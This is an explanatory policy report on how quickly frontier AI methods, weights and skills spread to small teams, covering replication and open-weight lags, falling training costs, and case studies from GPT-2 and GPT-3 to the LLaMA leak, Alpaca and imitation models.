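# How fast frontier AI know-how reaches small teams, and whether this limits governance

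## What AI know-how consists of and how its spread is timed

A few large laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at any given time, known as frontier models. The methods, programs and skills behind them later reach other companies, universities and sometimes single engineers, a process that researchers call diffusion. How long this takes has become a practical matter for governments. If a laboratory shows that a model can find serious faults in widely used software without human help, for example, a regulator would like to know when a team of five people will have the same ability. The answer depends on whether the team means to train such a model, alter one or pay to use one, and on what it still lacks.

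In this report, a "small team" is anything from one engineer to an organisation of about a hundred people, so five people is near the lower end. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models come up often in this subject, is too large to count as one.

### The parts of know-how and how each one spreads

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run and modify the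 model.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the technical inputs to a model, and adds the people who know how to combine them. Know-how covers everything a team must know or have to build or use advanced AI, except the chips and the money to pay for them. Its parts spread by quite different routes.

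Methods spread through papers, talks and gossip, and others can work out the details even if a laboratory doesn't publish them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which the news that something is possible persuades rivals to work on it too. Its example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

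Code spreads through public repositories, where anyone can copy it in minutes, but its effect is often indirect. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that runs to late 2022, covers nine models similar to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It describes a "diffusion cascade", in which developers release datasets, smaller models and software tools, and each release makes the large model easier to rebuild, even if its owner never publishes it.

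Developers can release a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. They cannot recall copies that others already hold, and Heim and Pilz describe the resulting spread as irreversible in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Weights could also spread through theft or a leak, but Rethink Priorities left both out of its case studies because neither seemed to have played a part by 2022.

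A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's service, either a website or a pay-per-use programming interface, so they receive its outputs but never its weights. Another developer can still acquire know-how from the model by training a second model, the student, to imitate those outputs. This is called distillation, a term specialists once used more narrowly. How much know-how transfers depends heavily on the student's size. Epoch AI gives figures for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025 that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest for school pupils, while a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other work.

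The last part is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing the work rather than from papers or code, such as a sense of which experiments are worth the computing power or why a training run has started to go wrong. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, call frontier AI knowledge "highly tacit and fast-moving". Researchers also carry more concrete knowledge in their heads, and Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of results from expensive experiments that competitors have not run.

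Knowledge of this kind moves when people change jobs. Fortune (2025), citing Reuters' sources, reported that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had gathered a team of 60 for her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, and that 20 of them came from OpenAI. A small organisation thus acquired years of frontier experience in a few months, but it can lose that experience just as quickly. By August 2026, four of the company's co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and one of them was reportedly returning to OpenAI. People also don't take all of their skill with them when they move. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* points out that a star's performance often depends on the colleagues, habits and unwritten knowledge around them. A team of five that hires one veteran therefore probably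 gains less than the veteran's old laboratory loses.

Many teams can use the same method or file of weights at once, but a chip that one team is using is unavailable to others. Sastry and colleagues add that chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a government or seller can withhold them. A frontier-scale training run could also cost hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2025, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), and laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Even a rival that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still have to do its own training run, which might take three months.

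### Building, adapting and using

Because of these differences, "having" a capability can mean building, adapting or using a model. A team builds a model when it trains one starting from random weights. It adapts a model when it trains existing weights further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning). It uses a model when it sends requests to one without changing the weights, whether the model runs on the developer's computers or the team's own. Writing software that lets a model search the web or run programs also counts as using it.

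Rethink Priorities estimated what it cost to build and use large language models in 2022. The figures are dated, but they show how skill and money trade off. Generating 150 million English words with GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface cost about $4,000 and required almost no expertise. Running a private copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size, for a day produced the same amount of text for $240 of computing, but the study assumed that setting it up would take an excellent computer science graduate three months of work.

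A developer with about $10 million for computing could have replicated GPT-3 with about four people who had a combined two years' experience of training large models. With about $2 million, the developer could not have afforded failed attempts, and so would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. The ranges around these estimates are wide ($3 million to $30 million for the larger budget), but they suggest that five people with outside funding could have been enough to build a frontier-style model in 2022.

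Adapting an existing model lies between the two. A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model starts with nearly everything the original training run produced and pays only for the last step. A report that a few engineers matched a famous model for a small sum may therefore be accurate but give little indication of what the capability cost to create. Adapting also depends on another developer releasing suitable weights or selling fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

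Developers also have more control over closed models, because they can refuse a request or close an account. Neither step stops a team that has a model's weights from running it.

### Three clocks

Studies of diffusion time it in three main ways.

**Replication lag** is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and another team's reproduction of it. Its length depends on what counts as reproduction. Under Rethink Priorities' strict test, the second team must train a model of identical architecture from random weights and score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Few developers attempt this. Most change something along the way and end up with a comparable or better model, which Rethink Priorities calls incremental research. Such a model doesn't count as a replication under the strict test, but it is just as relevant to a regulator worried about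 what the model can do.

The starting point for measuring a lag is also uncertain, because laboratories sometimes hold results back. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed the paper on Gopher, a rival model, by nine. A lag counted from publication leaves out those months, when the capability already existed.

**Open-weight lag** is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag for an open-weight model released on date D with score S on a capability index. The lag is D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or higher.

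In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb uses, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag therefore applies only to a score of 51, and how long open-weight models would take to reach 60 was still unknown. The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months for general capability and six to seven for hacking.

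**The yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability** measures how much less a team pays each year for the same result. Heim and Pilz split the cost of building a capability into two parts. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test, every nine months, or cut it by a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year. This fits the prices they report for the same task, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of nearly four a year.

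The pace seems to be higher for recent frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, not counting gains from cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year.

Cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Heim and Pilz distinguish between the access effect of falling costs, where a given level of performance needs less money, and the performance effect, where a given sum buys more performance. Their working paper with Nicholas Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), illustrates both with a large investor that reaches a capability first and a smaller one that reaches it later, when the large investor has moved well ahead. Heim and Pilz call the interval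 before many poorer groups can reproduce the capability the critical period. It can more plainly be called the preparation window, since governments and companies can use the time to build defences.

Measures of how long AI know-how takes to spread can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory spends $60 million on a training run and releases a closed model that passes a demanding test. Three months later, a rival laboratory releases a closed model that passes the same test. Nine months after the first release, a larger firm publishes an open-weight model that also passes. The replication lag is three months, and the open-weight lag is nine months.

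Now take five people with $300,000 who want to train such a model themselves. If the cost of training falls by a factor r each year, a team with budget B can afford a run that once cost C after

ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

The wait is just under three years if r is 6, 4.8 years if r is 3, and 2.3 years if r is 10. The formula also assumes that the team has the skill and the data, and that it learns of every improvement as soon as the large laboratories do. If the laboratories keep their best methods secret, the team waits longer.

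So the regulator's question has at least four answers in this case. The five people can use the capability through paid access on the day of release, under the developer's rules. They can run and adapt a model of their own after nine months, and they can afford to build one after about three years. The rival's success at three months shows that the original laboratory is no longer the only one with the know-how, but does little for the team. The order can also vary, since the open-weight lag would have been shorter than the rival's if the original laboratory had published its weights after two months.

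### Spread among developers and adoption by firms

All of these clocks measure how long know-how takes to spread among people who build or modify AI systems. Adoption by ordinary firms is much slower. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 22% of firms were using AI in July 2026, more than three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Baviskar and colleagues note that firms began to install electricity, and later computers, decades before the effect on economic growth became visible, because each firm first had to make costly changes to its working methods. Hiring skilled people appears to shorten this delay. In their preliminary data, firms that hired graduates trained by leading AI scientists later raised their productivity by 8 to 13%. But low adoption figures are weak evidence that know-how spreads slowly, because we can infer almost nothing from a retailer's delay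 in reorganising its warehouses about how soon five specialists can download a model and alter it.

Much existing policy is based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities need large, visible data centres. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and contrasts it with a "Proliferation" paradigm of small, downloadable and easily modified models. Rules take years to write and enforce. Whether they can still limit the harm from a capability that has begun to spread depends on which parts of the know-how reach small teams, how soon, and what governments and defenders can do in the meantime.

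## GPT-2 and GPT-3: replication in six months and in two years

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Others rebuilt GPT-2 within about six months, but nobody published a successful copy of GPT-3 for about two years. Although both models are far below today's frontier, they are worth comparing because GPT-3 used nearly the same method as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger.

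### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications*, the announcement, describes it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with over ten times the weights and ten times the data. OpenAI trained it on the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose, though users usually needed a few attempts for a good result. OpenAI released a technical paper and a small version with 124 million weights (117 million by its first count), but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

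OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. Its examples were misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. It also urged governments to track the spread of AI technologies more systematically.

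In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million weights that month, partly because it judged that many groups could train something as good, so there was less to gain from holding it back. A version with 774 million weights followed in August, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full release to 5 November. OpenAI gave selected partners in AI and security research early access to the larger versions.

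In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it didn't define replication. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had presented Grover, a model in the style of GPT-2, by May, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights by August. But no one had published a model as large as the full GPT-2. The Grover team kept its largest versions private, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. The full capability wasn't publicly available for some months partly because several other developers also chose not to release their largest models.

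Connor Leahy, who was working alone, was one of the people who had to make that choice. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (June 2019) describes his attempt to rebuild the full model on Google's specialised chips. He complains mostly about practical problems, such as confusing, overlapping documentation and unhelpful error messages. After talking to others, he decided not to release the result. He doubted its quality, but he pointed out in his *Addendum* that even a poor model could save someone a good deal of computing as the starting point for a better one.

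### OpenGPT-2

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, took the opposite view. In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, they released the weights of OpenGPT-2, their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to copy. Because the two students had no previous experience of language modelling, they concluded that a great many other people could do the same. They also thought that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

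The students adapted Grover's published code, changing its training objective to match GPT-2's and keeping its training settings almost unchanged. They turned text into numbers using the encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. Although the Grover team had kept its largest weights private, it supplied most of what the students needed to make their own.

The students had to rebuild the dataset. OpenAI had said that it collected web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, so they gathered such links from a public archive of Reddit posts. They extracted the text with free software, then removed near-duplicates, pages in other languages and anything shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also removed Wikipedia pages, because several standard tests draw on them. OpenAI hadn't published its exact cleaning rules, and the students tried to contact its researchers without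 success. They later found that documents in a sample OpenAI had released ran from 40 to 1,024 tokens, while their own had a minimum of 128 and no maximum.

Despite this, Gokaslan and colleagues report "similar perplexities over most datasets". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. OpenGPT-2 is therefore a close copy of GPT-2 in the everyday sense, but the quoted wording is too vague to show whether it would pass Rethink Priorities' strict test of replication.

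The students put the cost at about $50,000, which is the estimated value of cloud computing that Google donated through a research programme. Two Brown faculty members, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, were co-authors. Two beginners could therefore do the work in 2019, but they had the support of an established department and a donor.

The dataset stayed in use longer than the model. Two students had made it as a substitute for the data OpenAI refused to share, and they published it as OpenWebText for anyone to use. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports close to 500,000 downloads a month.

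### What the delay achieved

The public could download a model of GPT-2's size more than two months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI continued its staged release anyway, partly to give other developers a complete example of one. It judged the approach a success overall. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI thought the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating and had improved its understanding of how people might misuse the model.

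The partners did produce useful evidence. In one study by Cornell researchers, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI reports that a later Cornell survey gave credibility scores out of 10 of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more willing to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

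After nine months of study, the defences were still inadequate. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a usable system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. In November it advised against relying on detection alone.

OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November. This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, because the result would be the same if GPT-2 had never been very useful to spammers and propagandists. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as models grew more reliable, and noted that determined groups could train a model without waiting for a release.

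Staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the weights. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, compares it with the later release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman writes that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. Laboratories still limit early access to some models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

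### The cost of a GPT-2-grade model since 2019

Training GPT-2 is now an exercise, largely thanks to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who publishes small, readable programs for training language models. His *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000, based on 32 Google chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. The estimate relies on a 2019 Reddit discussion and a later description of the model, not on OpenAI's accounts, but it is close to the Brown students' $50,000.

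Karpathy's first widely noticed reproduction cost about $20, but it was only of the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how he trained the model on eight NVIDIA A100 chips. This version is about 8% of the size of the full model, and OpenAI had released it publicly on the day it announced GPT-2.

The following year, a hobbyist could afford to train a model that performed as well as the full GPT-2. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that Karpathy's new program could slightly outperform GPT-2 after 12 hours on a machine with eight newer H100 chips, which cost roughly $290 at about $24 an hour. By the end of January 2026, the time had fallen to 3.04 hours and the cost to about $73, according to Karpathy's figures in Willison (2026). The comparison uses CORE, a combined score from 22 tests, on which the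 new model scored 0.2585 and GPT-2 scored 0.2565. Karpathy used a different design, so the new model matches GPT-2's performance without being a replica.

The average yearly factor over the seven years is

(43,000 / 73)^(1/7) ≈ 2.5.

The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, or about 2.8 if the starting point is the students' $50,000 in August 2019. Both rates are lower than the sixfold yearly fall in training compute that Epoch AI estimates for recent frontier models.

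The cost fell unevenly, with a drop of three quarters between October 2025 and January 2026 alone. In March, contributors switched to a different public dataset and cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and Apidog, a software vendor, later reported a record of 1.65 hours. Many of the improvements came from another public project in which programmers compete to train small models quickly. GPT-2 therefore became cheap to reproduce partly because many skilled people worked on a fixed target and shared what they learned.

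The $73 covers one run of a finished recipe. It excludes the failed experiments behind the recipe and Karpathy's years of experience, which anyone who downloads the program benefits from for free. The run is also very small by current standards. It used 4.33 × 10^19 operations, according to nanochat's records, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is over 400,000 times higher.

### GPT-3 and the two-year wait

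GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. OpenAI described the model's design, training process and settings in a paper and sold access through a paid interface, but never released the weights. The design was hardly new. In a remark quoted in Willison's 2024 post, Karpathy said GPT-3 "didn't change too much at all about the model", apart from doubling the amount of text it could take in at once.

Ben Cottier's Rethink Priorities study of how models like GPT-3 spread covers nine models. Seven are "GPT-3-like", which he defines as predicting text, using all weights for every word and taking at least 10^23 operations to train. He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted some 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Many of his cost estimates span a factor of ten, and he warns that he generalises from a few cases in one narrow field.

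DeepMind was the first to surpass GPT-3, with a model called Gopher that it had by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. It didn't publish a paper on Gopher for another year. Meta's AI research group released an explicit copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, and Cottier counts 23 months between the two. On the 14 tests that both developers had used, OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average, which is only just within the 2% limit Cottier sets for replication. He admits that this limit is somewhat arbitrary.

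OPT-175B is only partly open, though many people describe it as open. Meta published the training code, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands could get approval. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, he was still 90% confident that the public couldn't freely download any model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The gap between frontier models and freely downloadable ones has since shrunk to months.

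Cottier's estimates of what the two models required are as follows, with his 90% ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
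| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The cost of the final run fell about sevenfold in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year. This is close to the rate for GPT-2, though the match may be a coincidence because the estimates have such wide ranges. Much of the saving came from Meta's use of A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the older V100 chips OpenAI had used, and which by 2022 cost about the same to rent.

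Meta's project lasted less than three months, and most of the two years passed before it began. The lag therefore mainly reflects how long it took until an organisation had the money, skill and desire to replicate GPT-3 and share the result.

### Why a published method was slow to copy

Cottier concludes that the cost of computing was the biggest obstacle. For a typical project to build a GPT-3-like model, he estimates that the total cost of computing was about 16 times the cost of salaries and 31 times the cost of collecting the raw data. Even with the cheaper hardware of 2022, Meta spent about 120 times what the Brown students' run had cost. A company might donate $50,000 of computing to two students with an interesting idea, but is much less likely to donate $6 million.

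GPT-3's greater size also made the engineering harder. At two bytes per weight, the full GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes, which fits easily in the memory of one chip. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and even the larger version of the A100 holds only 80. Training needs several times more memory than storing the weights. The team must therefore split the model across many chips, keep the chips working in step and recover when some fail. In April 2021, researchers published the first detailed account of how to combine the different ways of splitting a model across thousands of chips. With it they released software called Megatron-LM, which Meta's team later used heavily.

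Cottier's estimates of how skill and money trade off rest on a simple formula. If P is the list price of the final training run on chips working at their full theoretical speed, the total computing bill is

B = K × D × P / U.

Here U is the share of that speed the team achieves, D is the share of the list price it pays, and K is its total computing bill divided by the cost of the final run. For GPT-3 on A100 chips in 2022, P was about $820,000. A leading laboratory might reach half the theoretical speed (U = 0.5), save 70% by owning its chips (D = 0.3) and spend as much on experiments as on the final run (K = 2). Its bill would be just under $1 million. A less experienced team that reached 30% of the speed, rented at a 37% discount and spent four times as much on experiments as on the final run would pay about $8.6 million.

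The formula is crude, and Cottier is only 70% confident in his conclusions from it. But it helps explain why beginners copied GPT-2 and not GPT-3. A team that wasted computing on the same scale while copying GPT-2 would have lost at most a few hundred thousand dollars.

OpenAI's decisions about what to publish seem to have mattered less. Cottier's best example is EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy helped found in 2020 and that set out to replicate GPT-3 and release the result. It saved about a month by copying the training settings from OpenAI's paper, but the lack of public training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of a suitable dataset by about four weeks. The missing code delayed Meta, which had more people and money, by only about two weeks. All of these figures are rough guesses, but together they account for only a small part of a two-year wait.

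EleutherAI never reached its target. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Training took roughly 9.3 × 10^22 operations, or 30% of GPT-3's total. Better knowledge would have made up for much of this shortage of computing. DeepMind's research on its Chinchilla model, published in March 2022, showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

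The number of operations in a training run is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is now the number of tokens of training text. GPT-3 used 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Cottier calculates from DeepMind's findings that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would perform as well with 1.05 × 10^23 operations. EleutherAI had already used almost 90% of that number, so its volunteers were much closer to matching GPT-3 than the size of their model suggests, though they would have needed about four times as much text as OpenAI used. Cottier thinks that access to methods wasn't a serious obstacle, since most insights became public. EleutherAI's experience suggests that a published method can still be expensive, and that poorer teams suffer most until someone publishes a better one.

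Rich laboratories such as Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but Cottier thinks they weren't convinced that a model like GPT-3 would be worth the money until they saw its results. He estimates that if OpenAI had kept those results secret, another group would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

Once these companies were convinced, they had little reason to produce an exact copy or give it away. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that developers had built before OPT-175B by changing or improving on earlier work, and none had widely available weights. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company or volunteer group had built one without a larger partner. BLOOM, which came out in mid-2022, involved many academics but also relied on the AI company Hugging Face and over $3 million of computing from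 French state research agencies.

For people who only wanted to use such a model, these obstacles largely disappeared once one wealthy developer shared its weights. Cottier estimates that after May 2022 more groups had access to OPT-175B than had ever built a GPT-3-like model. He also estimates the cost of generating as much text as 1% of all tweets, every day for a year, which is close to what OpenAI had feared in 2019. With BLOOM on rented machines, he puts it very roughly at $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for the work of ten people.

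## Alpaca, DeepSeek-R1 and s1: adapting a downloaded model on a small budget

In 2022 a small team that wanted its own language model on the scale of GPT-3 needed several million dollars or a wealthy partner. Since early 2023, many teams have instead fine-tuned another organisation's model. Some have reported matching a famous commercial model for $600 or less, but the gains have ranged from little more than a change of style to real skill at competition mathematics.

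### The LLaMA leak and Alpaca

Meta launched LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. As with OPT-175B, researchers had to apply for the weights. Within about a week someone shared them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, after which anyone could download them.

Meta had trained the models on a lot of text for their size, so they were capable but still small enough to run on modest computers. Programmers shrank them further by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cut the smallest version to about 3.5 gigabytes. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* reports that on 11 March Artem Andreenko had the model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Two days later Anish Thite had it running on a phone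 at 26 seconds per token, and by the next day it was running on an older phone at one second per token.

LLaMA could continue text, but it often failed to do what a user asked because Meta hadn't trained it to follow instructions. Developers usually fix this by fine-tuning a model on thousands of requests paired with good responses, which are expensive for people to write. A group at Stanford University used a language model to write them instead.

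Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, spending under $600 in total on data and training. They started with 175 instructions and responses that people had written for an earlier project. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's paid models, and asked it for more, which produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

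The five students in the group compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who acknowledged that the test was small and not very diverse. They also found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which hasn't been true since 1974. They later took their public demonstration offline because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

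The $600 doesn't include what Meta and OpenAI spent on developing LLaMA and text-davinci-003. Meta's licence also ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms banned customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, a restriction at the centre of a much larger dispute in 2026. The Stanford group therefore limited Alpaca to academic research and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

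The Alpaca team did release the data and the recipe. They accepted that this would show everyone, including people with bad intentions, that the method worked, but thought it might also prompt others to prepare defences. They argued that once the recipe was public, publishing the data and code added little risk because the recipe was so simple.

On 6 June 2023, about three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the U.S. Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, given how little it had done to protect them. They also complained that LLaMA would write a scam letter posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what risks it had assessed beforehand and what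 it had done since to track misuse.

The senators recognised that open models help researchers find and fix faults. Even so, experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo inside the company. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it a month later, without his name, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A "moat" is a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as the memo's author.

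Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were both losing to people who worked on freely available models. He said outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The models he listed as having followed the leak included Vicuna, which a group of universities trained for $300, and GPT4All and Koala, which cost $100 each. When people compared Koala's answers with ChatGPT's in a test, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time.

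Much of his argument rested on a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a table W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables:

new W = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full correction contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction needs 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. Sernau put the reduction at up to several thousandfold. Eric Wang, a programmer, used LoRA to repeat Alpaca's fine-tuning within hours on a single consumer graphics card. People could also share the small correction as a separate file, without copying Meta's weights, and add one person's correction to another's.

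Sernau concluded that many quick improvements to small models would overtake a few slow improvements to giant ones. He also doubted that secrecy could help Google, because its researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some of its small models.

Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed with it, but confirmed in an interview reported in *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real* that he thought it was genuine. By the end of May, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had tested the memo's claim that the best cheap models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

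### What the cheap copies had learned

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of ChatGPT's ability a weaker model gains from training on ChatGPT's outputs. The Berkeley group had good reason to check, because seven of its eight members had built Koala. The group fine-tuned the full GPT-2 and the two smallest versions of LLaMA, and varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

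For a broad imitation of ChatGPT, "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used conversations that other people had already published, so there was no need to pay OpenAI for them. About 50,000 came from ShareGPT, a website where users post their chats, and the rest came from a research collection and public Discord channels. For a narrow imitation, the paper started with ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge drawn from Wikipedia, and used ChatGPT to write 6,000 more in the same style.

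About 70 paid raters then compared the broad imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which answer was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. This result agreed with the earlier reports about Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala.

Standard tests gave a very different result. The broad imitations did no better than plain LLaMA on general knowledge, programming or factual questions, and sometimes did worse. These are the percentages of Natural Questions they answered correctly:

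| | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| After broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| After narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31.

The raters had largely rewarded style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time, nearly matching the 83% rate at which two separate ChatGPT answers agree on this. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, about machine-learning algorithms, the imitation copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got all the facts wrong, which a rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed.

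The students' 90 to 89 result for Alpaca came from the same kind of comparison, so it is weak evidence that Alpaca matched text-davinci-003. The students were better qualified than most paid raters, but most requests were for things like emails and social media posts, where style matters a lot.

Gudibande and colleagues attributed the failure to the small amount of training. Their imitation data was perhaps a thousandth of the text used in a model's original training, which gives it most of its knowledge. Adding more imitation data hardly helped, but starting from a larger model, called the base model, helped a great deal. They concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models, and that imitators posed little threat to a company with a much stronger base model.

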